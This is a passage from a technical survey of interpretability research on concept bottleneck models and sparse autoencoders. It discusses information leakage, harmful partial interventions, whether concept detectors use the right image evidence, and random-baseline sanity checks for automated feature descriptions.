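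| Shuffled annotations | The retrained model still predicts the label | Whether the original model uses the same route |
| True concepts in place of scores | Accuracy drops | Leakage hidden by the benefit of correct concepts |

The knee x-rays are an example of the third row. With all ten concepts, the jointly trained model had an error of 0.42 and the oracle had an error of 0.16, so there was no surplus to measure. Yet a model trained the same way with only one concept had leaked heavily.

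A low value can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed the average extra information about the label for four kinds of bottleneck. It was 0.052 for the standard design and 0.108 for the worst one, but only 0.002 for an "energy-based" design. That design predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concept scores don't need to carry extra information.

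Parisini and colleagues defend the averages because, in their experiments, the averages were better than two earlier purity scores at predicting how models respond to corrections. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* uses two tests of its own and finds that a label-free bottleneck leaks strongly, because its inference layer predicts the class from small differences in the concept scores.

### The case for leaving some leakage in

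*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) disputes the view, held by most researchers until recently, that leakage is a defect to remove. Its main argument is that concept lists are almost always incomplete. A model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales will often fail if it can use only the concepts on its list. Label-free methods produce longer lists, but their models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. People won't use a concept-based model unless the missing information reaches the prediction somehow.

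He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose each concept's representation $\hat{C}_i$ has a part $\bar{C}_i$, which a user overwrites when she corrects the concept, and a remainder $R_i$, which she leaves alone. Let $R$ be all the remainders together, and let the subscript $-i$ mean "all the concepts except $i$". The conditions are:

- Sufficiency: $I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$, so the remainders contain everything in the input that matters for the label and that the true concepts leave out.
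- Localisation: $I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$, so what concept $i$ contributes to the label is in the part that the user can overwrite.

To encourage this, training adds a term $\mathcal{L}_{int}$, the error on the label when the model receives the true value of every concept. Espinosa Zarlenga applied it to a bird classifier with only 22 named scores and 500 unnamed ones, which allowed plenty of leakage, and compared it with a model without leakage, whose inference layer had been trained on true concepts. The leaky model identified 73.3% of the birds and the other 47.6%, although their concept scores were about equally good. The leaky model also gained more from corrections.

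He then compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, almost as many as two copies of the non-leaky model shared when trained from different starting points. Without $\mathcal{L}_{int}$, the overlap was only 2.0. He concludes that if the non-leaky model counts as interpretable, the leaky one should too.

The overlap is good evidence that the leaky model uses the named concepts in much the same way. It doesn't show how much those concepts contribute in total, since 500 smaller weights can together outweigh five large ones. The additional 26 percentage points of accuracy must come mostly from the unnamed scores.

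In another experiment, he trained an ordinary network without any concept loss but with $\mathcal{L}_{int}$, which meant that the true concept values repeatedly overwrote 22 chosen neurons during training. Although nothing required those neurons to detect the concepts on their own, they came to predict them with an average AUC of 0.81. His explanation is that the simplest place for the network to put a concept is where the later layers already read it from. A state's role in later layers can apparently shape what activates it.

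Espinosa Zarlenga also objects that "leakage makes models less interpretable" is unfalsifiable until someone defines interpretability. That is a fair criticism of the general claim, but D1 makes a narrower question testable: whether a score's name fits it. The tail score fails that test. His bird model might pass, because its 500 unnamed scores can hold the extra information and keep it out of the named ones. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using "leakage" both for information inside a named score and for information that bypasses it.

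### When users correct only some of the concepts

$\mathcal{L}_{int}$ trains a model for a user who corrects every concept, but a radiologist will usually check two or three and leave the rest. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, examine what happens then. They define the harm of correcting a set $S$ of concepts as the change in the average error on the label,

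$$\eta(S) = \mathcal{R}_S - \mathcal{R}_\varnothing$$

where $\mathcal{R}_S$ is the error after the corrections and $\mathcal{R}_\varnothing$ the error before them. They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. "Arbitrarily large" depends on their use of squared error, which has no upper limit.

An invented example shows how a correction can do harm even if both conditions hold exactly. A knee needs treatment if and only if it has a bone spur. The model's "spur" score is wrong for one x-ray in ten, equally often with and without a spur, and an unnamed score is 1 in exactly those cases. The inference layer reverses the spur score whenever the unnamed score is 1, so every recommendation is correct. If a radiologist corrects a wrong spur score, the unnamed score is still 1, so the layer reverses her correct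 answer and the recommendation becomes wrong. The spur score has an ordinary meaning only in combination with a second score that she can't interpret.

The theorem rules out using the two conditions as a safety check. It doesn't refute Espinosa Zarlenga's position, because he didn't claim that the conditions are enough. He states that they concern only the representations, while the effect of a correction also depends on the inference layer.

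The experiments raise further doubts about his proposal. Verghese and colleagues trained bird classifiers on 80 different sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With $\mathcal{L}_{int}$, correcting all 50 slightly reduced the average error, but in 91.2% of the orders the error was at some point higher than with no corrections. They then added a second training term that penalises any increase in error when a user corrects one more concept. This reduced the share of such orders to 51.4% and left species accuracy at about 78%.

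The 91.2% overstates the problem, because a tiny increase at one of 50 stages is enough to count. The largest increase in each order averaged 0.0054, whereas correcting everything without either term had raised the error by 0.0198. These are averages over all the birds, so a correction that counts as harmless can still make the prediction worse for many of them. The models trained with $\mathcal{L}_{int}$ also had somewhat less accurate concept scores than the models without it, so training a model to respond well to corrections is evidently a different goal from training its scores to fit their names.

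Corrections did more harm when the list of concepts left out more of what matters for the label, which is consistent with leakage being one cause. Another possible cause is an unfamiliar combination of features. If a user corrects "black wings" but leaves a wrong score for "black back", the scores may describe a combination that no bird in the training data had. Verghese and colleagues point out that this can cause errors in the inference layer even when the list is complete. A harmful correction is therefore a reason to suspect that a score means something other than its name, but not proof. A helpful correction is even weaker evidence that a score matches its name, since some leaky models respond very well to corrections.

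### When the name still fits

A score's meaning depends on how the rest of the model uses it. Similarly, a witness's "yes" also reveals her accent, but it doesn't mean that she comes from Glasgow, because the court ignores the accent. If the inference layer rounds the tail score, 0.99 and 0.95 have the same effect. A probe could still recover the species from the score, but the score works as "tail" and the name fits. If the layer treats the two values differently, 0.95 works as "cat". An externalist could insist that the score still means "tail", because the annotators used that word, and that the inference layer misuses it, but the user would be misled either way.

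Some extra information is harmless even though the model uses it. A tail half hidden behind a sofa may get 0.6 instead of 0.99, so the score carries information about the sofa. A user who reads the score as the model's confidence isn't misled, provided that the inference layer also gives less weight to an uncertain tail. The tail score of 0.95 for cats is different, because the layer uses it as evidence of a cat rather than as slightly lower confidence that there is a tail.

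When the extra information is in separate, unnamed scores, the named scores usually keep their meaning. The explanation is then incomplete, but each word in it can still be accurate. The bone-spur example is the exception, because the unnamed score there determines whether a high "spur" score means that a spur is present or absent.

Researchers can check all of these cases without knowing what the extra information is. They take two inputs with the same true concept, swap the model's scores for that concept, and see whether the predictions change. Giving a cat a dog's tail score changes nothing if the inference layer rounds the score, but changes the prediction from cat to dog if it doesn't. Swapping a correct spur score for an incorrect one also exposes the hidden reversal. With the half-hidden tail, the prediction may become more or less certain, as it should when confidence changes. The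 result applies only to the inference layer tested. If developers later train a new layer on the same scores, it may learn to use a difference that the old one ignored, and "tail" can stop being an accurate name for the score even if the detector hasn't changed.

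## Whether a concept is detected from the right evidence

A detector for "red beak" should respond to the beak, not to features that accompany red beaks. Swapping two scores shows how the inference layer uses them, but not what in the picture produced them. A score named "red beak" could work as "red beak" in the later layers, with no leakage, and still come from a wing pattern that red-beaked birds happen to share.

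Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, make this precise. The local region $\mathcal{L}_j(x)$ of concept $j$ is a smallest set of input features that is enough to predict the concept. A detector $g_j$ respects locality if changes elsewhere leave its score alone:

$$g_j(x') = g_j(x) \quad \text{whenever } x' \text{ and } x \text{ agree on } \mathcal{L}_j(x)$$

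The definition depends on which pictures count as possible. If every red-beaked bird has a white wing bar, a patch of wing is enough to predict "red beak", so the local region could be on the wing. The region has to be the beak only if the possible pictures include birds whose beaks and wings vary separately. In practice, researchers use regions that people have marked.

### Why accuracy can't settle it

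When concepts occur together, a detector can score well without ever using the part it is named after. Raman and colleagues give a bound for this. Suppose there are $s$ clues, each present in at least a share $\beta$ of the pictures, and each clue predicts the concept with probability at least $1-\alpha$ when it is present. A detector that uses only the clues then has an error of at most

$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

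With five clues, each present in half the pictures and 98% reliable, the bound is about 5%. It holds only if the clues are roughly independent, because three clues that always appear together provide no more evidence than one.

The standard bird data are an extreme case, because Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concept labels. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, point out that a network could get every concept right by recognising the species and outputting its list of concepts. They also found that these class-level labels agree with the labels given to individual pictures (instance-level labels) only about 82% of the time. Bottleneck models match the class-level labels about 97% of the time, so they seem to predict many concepts that nobody could see in the picture. Some of the disagreement must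 come from labelling mistakes, since a single online worker labelled each picture, but agreement rises only to 84% where the workers were most certain.

### Maps and edits

One kind of test uses a relevance map, a saliency map for a concept's score instead of the final label. In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) compute the map, draw a fixed-size box around its peak and check whether the annotated part lies inside. Their concept trustworthiness score is the share of pictures in which it does, averaged over concepts. In their opening example, the map for "grey forehead" peaks on the bird's underparts.

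The other kind of test edits the picture. When Huang and colleagues removed the head of that bird, the probability of "grey forehead" fell only from 86.4% to 82.7%. Because any black patch may disturb a network, Raman and colleagues compared masking the part a concept refers to with masking a part that belongs to another concept. On the bird data, masking the concept's own part changed a standard bottleneck's scores by 0.113 on average, and masking the other part changed them by 0.107. The difference was larger on photographs of everyday objects, 0.144 against 0.095.

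A stricter test replaces the part instead of hiding it. For *SUB* (2025), Bader, Girrbach and colleagues used an image generator to make 38,400 pictures of familiar bird species with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. They filtered the pictures with a vision-language model and human checks, then tested whether concept models detected the new attribute and no longer reported the old one.

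| | Detects the new attribute | Rejects the old one |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, jointly trained | 34.3% | 54.0% |
| Concept embedding model (a vector for each concept) | 45.7% | 87.2% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% |

The two columns have to be read together, because a detector that always answers "no" gets 0% in the first and 100% in the second. It is therefore a little unfair to stress, as Bader and colleagues do, that every model detects the new attribute less often than a coin toss would. A detector that only looked up the species would get 0% in both columns, and random guessing would average 50%. The jointly trained bottleneck averages 44%, so the species evidently has a strong influence on its scores. The concept embedding model averages 66%, but only 42% when Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, repeated the test with their own version of the model.

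Label-free bottlenecks have a similar weakness, which comes from the models that supply their scores. When Bader and colleagues asked several vision-language models to choose among the possible values of an attribute, the best model picked the new value 46.8% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people and 9.3% for guessing.

### Playing cards and chest x-rays

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, suspected that the bird data caused the problem, rather than bottleneck models themselves. They generated pictures of three playing cards, treating each card as a concept and labelling each picture with the hand's rank in Three Card Poker. Every card named in the concept labels was visible, so those labels contained no mistakes. One set of 10,000 pictures used random cards. A second used varied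 hands, balanced so that each rank was about equally common. The third used class-level concepts, with only one fixed hand for each of six ranks and 11 different cards in all.

They then measured what share of the positive relevance on the three cards fell on the correct one. A detector that relied on all three cards equally would score about a third.

| Training pictures | Concept accuracy | Relevance on the right card |
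|---|---|---|
| Random cards | 99.93% | mostly 70–80% |
| Varied poker hands | 99.91% | mostly 70–80% |
| One fixed hand per rank | 99.99% | low for most cards |
| Varied poker hands, no concept labels | 50.25% | 30–40% |

So bottleneck models can learn to use the right evidence without changes to their design. The model with the highest concept accuracy was the one whose detectors relied mostly on the wrong cards.

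Furby and colleagues attribute these errors to cards that always appear together, such as the two, three and four of hearts. The two and the four appear only in the straight flush, so training on these hands could not separate them, but the three also appears in the straight. The four of diamonds and the ten of hearts each appear in two different hands as well, yet their detectors still went wrong, while those for the four of clubs and the four of spades worked correctly. A lack of variety explains why a detector can rely on the wrong card, but it doesn't predict which detectors will. Raman and colleagues also found that training on more varied combinations of concepts made scores depend less on the rest of the picture.

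The results were weaker on real images. Furby and colleagues trained models to detect 13 findings, such as fractures and fluid, in about 223,000 chest x-rays, using instance-level labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. At best, just under 40% of the relevance fell inside the regions that two radiologists had outlined. With class-level labels, the maps highlighted much the same area for every finding. The models trained on these labels still did better on "lung opacity", presumably because that area was the right one for it.

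### The head as a stand-in for the bird

The card experiment changes the hands and the number of concepts along with the type of label. Saralajew and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on the bird data, changing only the labels and keeping the pictures, the 112 concepts and the network the same. Their network computes each concept score from a single 33-by-33-pixel patch, so they could see where a score came from without a relevance map.

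With class-level labels, the score peaked near the right part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. With instance-level labels, the figures were 59% and 46%. A bird's head is distinctive of its species, so when all birds of a species share one list of concepts, the head predicts the whole list. The "wing" and "tail" scores therefore came largely from the head, and on a causal theory of content they would represent something about heads. Instance-level labels reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, since only 8% of tail concepts and 4% of leg concepts peaked near the right part.

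Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the relevant part in pictures given to a concept embedding model. The model's concept scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.034 on average, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. The model was using the part to choose the species, but its score for that part depended little on how the part looked.

### Concepts tied to example pictures

Several designs try to build a link between concepts and visible evidence into the model. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) does this for label-free bottlenecks, using concepts that GPT-4o composes from parts and attributes. Two designs from 2026 start from human labels.

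Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, give every concept a set of example pictures. A segmentation network first cuts the image into parts. An encoder turns each part into a vector $z$ and compares it with $m$ learned prototypes $e_1, \ldots, e_m$. The probability of choosing prototype $j$ is

$$q(j) = \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, e_j))}{\sum_{k=1}^m \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, e_k))}$$

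where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity. Each prototype has a picture and a list of concepts, and the image part takes over the list. A user can look up "brown hair" and find that, for this model, it means "looks like this picture or like that one". Halfway through training, the method replaces every prototype with the most similar real image part, so that the pictures stay recognisable.

Colamonaco and colleagues compared the design with three other concept models and an ordinary network, and it wasn't more accurate. On birds it got 90.0% of the concepts right, against 89.9% for a standard bottleneck, and on faces 78.5% against 81.3%. People can repair it, though. When the model was trained on pairs of handwritten digits with some wrong concept labels, deleting the faulty prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

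A prototype is an example, so Räz's problem with examples applies to the table of prototypes, which Colamonaco and colleagues present as making the meaning of each concept explicit. A picture of a bird with a long red beak fits "red beak", "long beak" and the name of the species equally well. "Looks like" means similar as measured by the encoder, and the user can't see what that measure is based on. Using small image parts as prototypes narrows the possible meanings, since a cut-out of hair can't show a beard. But for the bird data, Colamonaco and colleagues treated the whole picture as one part, so a user who inspects the prototypes for "red beak" sees entire birds.

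### Concepts tied to marked regions

Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, instead train the detectors on regions that people have marked. Their model divides the image into a 16-by-16 grid, with a feature vector $F(p)$ at each position $p$. A concept $c$ has a filter $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$, and its score is the average over all positions:

$$z_c = \frac{1}{256} \sum_p \big(w_c \cdot F(p) + b_c\big)$$

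Three extra training terms shape these scores. The first matches the features of a marked beak to the "beak" filter rather than to other filters. The second rewards positive values inside the marked region and penalises them outside it. The third rewards the model if blurring the marked region lowers the score more than blurring other regions of similar size. After training, the model needs only the image as input.

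Yan and colleagues compared their model with twelve other bottleneck models, including the prototype design, on six datasets. On a version of Huang and colleagues' trustworthiness score, it beat the best competitor by 8.6 to 42.2 percentage points. On birds it scored 98.4%, against 56.2% for the runner-up and 51.7% for the prototype design. It still came first on all six datasets when only 5% of the training images had concept labels and regions.

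The comparison favours their model, because training directly shaped the maps that the test measured, and most competitors never saw the regions. The test is also lenient, since the box covers about 16% of the image and on most datasets only has to touch the region. The removal test, which removed regions in a different way from training, is better evidence. Depending on the dataset, removing the right region lowered scores by an average of 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations, while removing other regions lowered them by an average of at most 0.21. Without the third training term, the drop for the right region was only 0.10 to 0.84, although the trustworthiness scores hardly changed. Two detectors can therefore have maps that look equally good but depend on the right region to very different degrees.

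Locating concepts more accurately also did little to improve recognition. When Yan and colleagues removed all three terms, the trustworthiness score on birds fell from 98.4% to 17.8%, but mean average precision, a measure of how well the scores rank pictures, rose from 32.0% to 32.8%.

### Concepts without a place

Whether a street scene is crowded depends on how many people are in it and how close together they stand, which no single region shows. Raman and colleagues treat the whole image as the local region for such a concept. Any detector for the concept then satisfies locality automatically, even one that recognises "crowded" by the stadium in the background. Yan and colleagues leave such concepts, including a bird's size and shape and whether a face looks young, out of the region training.

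When a concept can't be tied to one region of an image, researchers can still test it by editing the image. They can remove people from the street one by one and leave the stadium in place, or put the same crowd in a park. The concept's score should fall as people are removed and stay high when the crowd is moved. "Malignant" is harder to test because a scan shows where a tumour is but doesn't directly show that it is malignant. Doctors infer malignancy from signs such as an irregular edge or growth into the surrounding tissue, and a mask drawn tightly around the tumour could cut off some of this evidence. The right evidence for such a concept is whatever signs doctors accept, so researchers have to edit those signs.

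### When people go by context too

Saralajew and colleagues show a picture of a bird with only its head visible, yet the annotator marked concepts for the body and tail. They count this as noise, and it may be. But a birdwatcher who sees only a crow's head above a fence can reasonably say that the bird has black wings, and the word "wings" keeps its usual meaning even though she can't see them.

Replacing a part is a better test of meaning than hiding it. Raman and colleagues object that a model still predicts a bird's tail colour after they black out the tail, but a birdwatcher would do the same, which weakens this evidence. Unlike a detector that uses the head as a stand-in, she would change her answer if she then saw that the tail was a different colour. When parts were replaced in Bader and colleagues' test, people named the new attribute 94% of the time, but the bottleneck models mostly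 didn't.

### When the test itself is unreliable

Relevance maps disagree with each other. Alshami and colleagues applied three common methods to the same models and measured the share of positive relevance inside the annotated region. These are the averages for three of the six models on the bird data:

| Method | Standard bottleneck | Concept embedding model | Almudévar and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
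| Grad-CAM | 28% | 40% | 26% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 65% | 68% | 53% |
| Input × Gradient | 22% | 29% | 29% |

The last model ranks lowest of all six with Grad-CAM but ties for first with Input × Gradient. One standard bottleneck gets anywhere from 22% to 65% depending on the method, so a single figure is a poor guide to where its evidence lies. Some findings hold for all three methods, such as lower shares on two datasets with smaller parts, although a small region would also receive less relevance if relevance were spread at random.

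Maps have a deeper limitation in most modern networks because the features at one position can contain information from the whole image. A map that peaks on the beak shows where the network stored the information it used, and that information may include the bird's species. Saralajew and colleagues avoid this by computing each score from a small patch of the image, but concept accuracy then falls from 95.8% to 90.4%, partly because some shapes and patterns are larger than the patch.

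Edits can also mislead. Raman and colleagues trained a network on simple shapes that varied independently, so it had no accompanying features to exploit. It identified every shape correctly, and masking a different shape changed its scores by only 0.05. Yet an optimiser could push a score from one extreme to the other by altering pixels outside the shape's region. This detector fails the strict definition completely. But ordinary pictures do not contain such alterations, so they are a reason to worry about deliberate attacks and a poor reason to say that "triangle" is the wrong name for what the network detects.

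### Location as evidence

A concept can have its usual meaning without being detected from the right location. "Crowded" has no location, and the birdwatcher still means wings when she judges from the head. Looking in the right location also doesn't guarantee that a detector has learned the concept. A detector that looks only at the beak might respond to its length instead of its colour. In Furby and colleagues' fixed hands, the "five of clubs" detector pointed to the right card, but the detectors for the other two cards in that hand also pointed to the five of clubs, apparently because the model used it as a sign of the whole pair.

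The part of the image a concept's score comes from is stronger evidence against the concept's name than for it. If a "wing" score comes from the head even when the wing is in plain view, the name is probably wrong, but a score that comes from the wing still fits many other names. For the name to be right, the score does seem to need to follow the named property when that property is visible and changes on its own. If someone repaints a red beak yellow and the "red beak" score stays high, the score doesn't mean "red beak", even if its relevance map fits the beak perfectly.

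## Testing whether concepts discovered without labels mean anything

Repainting a beak is a good test for a detector that already has a name, but a direction from a sparse autoencoder starts without a name and may not represent any concept. Researchers first have to find out whether it does. They began by asking people, then used language models, and have recently started to check how well random directions do on the same tests.

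### Asking people

In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) wanted TCAV explanations that don't depend on a user to think of the concepts. Their method, ACE, takes 50 images of one class and cuts each into patches at three levels of detail. It runs the patches through the network, groups those with similar activations, discards outliers and computes a TCAV score for each group. They proposed three criteria for the resulting concepts:

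- Meaningfulness: an example of the concept means something on its own, and different people associate similar meanings with it.
- Coherency: examples of the concept look alike and differ from examples of other concepts.
- Importance: the model needs the concept to predict the class correctly.

In a test of coherency, 30 people looked at sets of six patches and picked the one that didn't belong. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. In a test of meaningfulness, they chose between four patches from one concept and four random patches from the same class, and picked the concept 95.6% of the time. They then described it in one word, and on average 56% of them gave the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

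To test the concepts' importance, Ghorbani and colleagues added them to images or removed them from images, starting with those that had the highest TCAV scores. Adding the top five concepts restored about 80% of the network's original accuracy, and removing the top five made it misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly.

The coherency result is weaker evidence of meaning than it seems, because the test rewards uniformity and ACE selects patches for uniformity. Hand-labelled concepts, which certainly have a meaning, scored slightly lower than ACE's groups. The one-word test comes closer to testing meaning, but the labels "person" and "face" lead to different predictions about a photograph of somebody's back. Neither test included groups from an untrained network, which might also put patches of the same colour or texture together.

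### Asking a language model

Nobody can run a questionnaire for tens of thousands of directions. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe each direction and predict how strongly it would respond to other passages. A common version now asks for a yes or no. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, proceed as follows:

1. They collect up to 15 passages that activate the direction most strongly.
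2. A language model reads them and writes a short description, such as "sentiment terms".
3. They assemble 100 test passages, 50 that activate the direction to varying degrees and 50 random ones that don't.
4. A second model, which sees only the description, predicts for each passage whether the direction is active.

The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.5.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, tested an earlier version of this score the way psychologists test a questionnaire. Two runs on the same concepts correlated at less than 0.9, their minimum for a reliable measure. They also asked people to rate how easily they could make sense of the words that activate a concept and, separately, of the words that the concept makes the model more likely to produce. They compared people's rankings of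 the concepts with the score's using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they are unrelated. The rankings agreed fairly well for the activating words (0.54) but hardly at all for the words made more likely (0.09). The average similarity of the activating words, which takes much less computation, matched people's rankings of those words about as well (0.56).

The automated score leaves out a direction's effect on later layers, which is a serious gap if a state's role in those layers is part of its content. In one case that Li and colleagues describe, "north", "west" and "eastern" activate a direction, which then promotes "bound", "ward" and "coast". Both lists suggest compass directions, but the automated score uses only the first. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap between description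 scores and usefulness for steering across 90 autoencoders for three language models. The rank correlation ($\tau$) between an autoencoder's average description score and its usefulness for steering was 0.30. In a pair of autoencoders, the one with better descriptions therefore also steered better about 65% of the time, against 50% for unrelated rankings. The relation disappeared when they considered only the directions that changed the model's next-word predictions most.

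### Passages that ought to activate a direction

The description score also misses something on the input side. Let $F$ mean that the direction is active and $D$ that the description fits the passage. If the second model applies the description perfectly, the expected score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} P(D \mid F) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(\text{not } D \mid \text{not } F)$$

A user who reads the label "watermelon" also expects the direction to be active whenever a passage mentions watermelons. The probability of this is $P(F \mid D)$, which doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose one passage in 10,000 mentions watermelons, and the direction is active for a fifth of those passages and no others. The 50 random passages will almost never include one that mentions watermelons, so the expected score is above 0.9999, even though the direction is inactive for 80% of the passages that do.

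Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, estimate this missing probability, which they call feature sensitivity. This measure is different from the information measure of the same name. A language model reads 15 passages that activate the direction and writes ten new ones of the same kind. The sensitivity is the share of the new passages that also activate the direction. The method doesn't use a description of the direction, because a careless one could make a reliable direction look unreliable.

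They applied this to an autoencoder with about a million directions, trained on Google's open model Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 directions with description scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. To check that the new passages were similar to real examples, they mixed 62 that had failed to activate their direction with real examples and asked human raters to compare them. The raters couldn't tell 79% of the failed passages from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the direction.

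Tian and colleagues conclude that many interpretable directions have poor sensitivity, but 82 of 1,347 is only 6%. The share could be higher among the directions they excluded, which made up 79% of their sample. Most of those were active too rarely to supply 15 passages, or stopped responding when they shortened the passages. Average sensitivity also falls as autoencoders grow, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 directions to 0.85–0.87 with a million. One known cause is feature absorption. If an autoencoder has directions for both "maths" and "algebra", it can reduce the penalty on active directions by leaving "maths" inactive when "algebra" is active. The "maths" direction then means something like "maths other than algebra".

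A direction with low sensitivity may still respond to a specific property that the language model and the raters both missed, as with the direction that responds to only some apostrophes. Low sensitivity is therefore evidence against the name people would give the direction, but much weaker evidence that no name would fit.

### Recovering features that researchers planted

All these scores apply to directions that an autoencoder has already found. Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether autoencoders find the right directions, using artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made each artificial activation vector a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They trained four popular kinds of autoencoder on this data, setting each to use the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time.

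In the more realistic version, some features were active in about 6% of cases and others in only three per million. All four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but they recovered different shares of the features. TopK, which allows a fixed number of active directions per input, recovered 43%. The other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of which were among the most common features. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while the other three still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them matched 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

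Some arithmetic helps explain these results. In the realistic version, where feature frequencies vary, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so an autoencoder can explain much of the variance with those alone. When all features are equally common, it can still explain much of the variance because it has so many directions to use. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the best match for any given vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 and accounts for about 11% of its squared length. Choosing 20 directions in turn, each the best match for what the earlier ones left over, would account for roughly 90%. An autoencoder chooses all its directions at once and does less well, but it evidently doesn't need the right ones to reconstruct a vector fairly accurately.

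The features in this experiment occurred independently of each other, which is unrealistic, and Korznikov and colleagues expect real data to be harder. TopK's success shows that recovery is possible in principle, but its advantage didn't carry over to a real language model, where partly random versions did about as well as trained ones on the usual tests.

### Making part of the autoencoder random

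Those partly random versions are null baselines. An autoencoder has two sets of weights for each direction. The encoder weights determine which inputs activate it, and the decoder weights determine the vector that it adds to the reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues restricted one set or the other:

- Frozen decoder: every direction adds a fixed random vector, and only the encoder learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the vectors start out random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point.
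- Frozen encoder: random weights determine what activates each direction, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

On Gemma 2 2B, the best baseline on each test scored close to the fully trained autoencoder, with 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The probing test picks the single direction that best indicates a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately it predicts that concept. The editing test replaces some of the values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

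| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on everything. Across several models and settings, the trained version was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, even with only three runs of each. The probing result is still damaging, because the trained autoencoder beats guessing by 0.22 and the frozen decoder, whose vectors were never trained, beats it by 0.19. Each autoencoder has 73,728 directions, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that some of them will track almost any concept by chance.

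The editing score is also hard to interpret because it averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing gets about 0.5. In a later layer of the same model, every version, trained or not, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, which suggests that none of them succeeded at the test.

The description scores depend heavily on the baseline. A description score depends only on what activates a direction, and the 0.87 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, whose encoder was free to learn. In the frozen-encoder baseline, what activates each direction is random. Only about 30% of its directions scored above 0.7, whereas the trained autoencoder averaged 0.90, so training does seem to make a large difference to description scores.

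Even the vectors in the soft-frozen decoder are not fully random, because training can move them toward features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of them being able to align with a given feature is less than one in $10^{315}$. But a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that point. That is far above the 0.02 or so that is typical of two random vectors in this layer's 2,304 dimensions. When they raised the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the possible 0.6 to about 0.3, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. Both scores held up well, but vectors under the tighter limit can still learn something.

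The authors describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. That seems right, because the experiments show that good scores on these tests don't require accurately learned directions. The trained directions could still be meaningful.

### Making the whole network random

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders as usual, but on the activations of randomized language models. They used the open Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Another language model described 100 directions from each autoencoder and tried to tell which highlighted words activated them.

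The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a fresh random vector every time a word appeared, so that "lion", for example, had no consistent representation. The scores then fell almost to chance.

The control suggests why random networks do so well. If the same word always enters as the same vector, even random layers will tend to treat it in a similar way each time, and an autoencoder can find a direction for it. A simple model makes this more precise. Suppose an input $x$ is a sum of a few active features, $x = Dz + \text{noise}$, where the columns of $D$ are the features' directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. A layer that multiplies $x$ by a random matrix $W$ gives

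$$Wx = (WD)z + W \cdot \text{noise}$$

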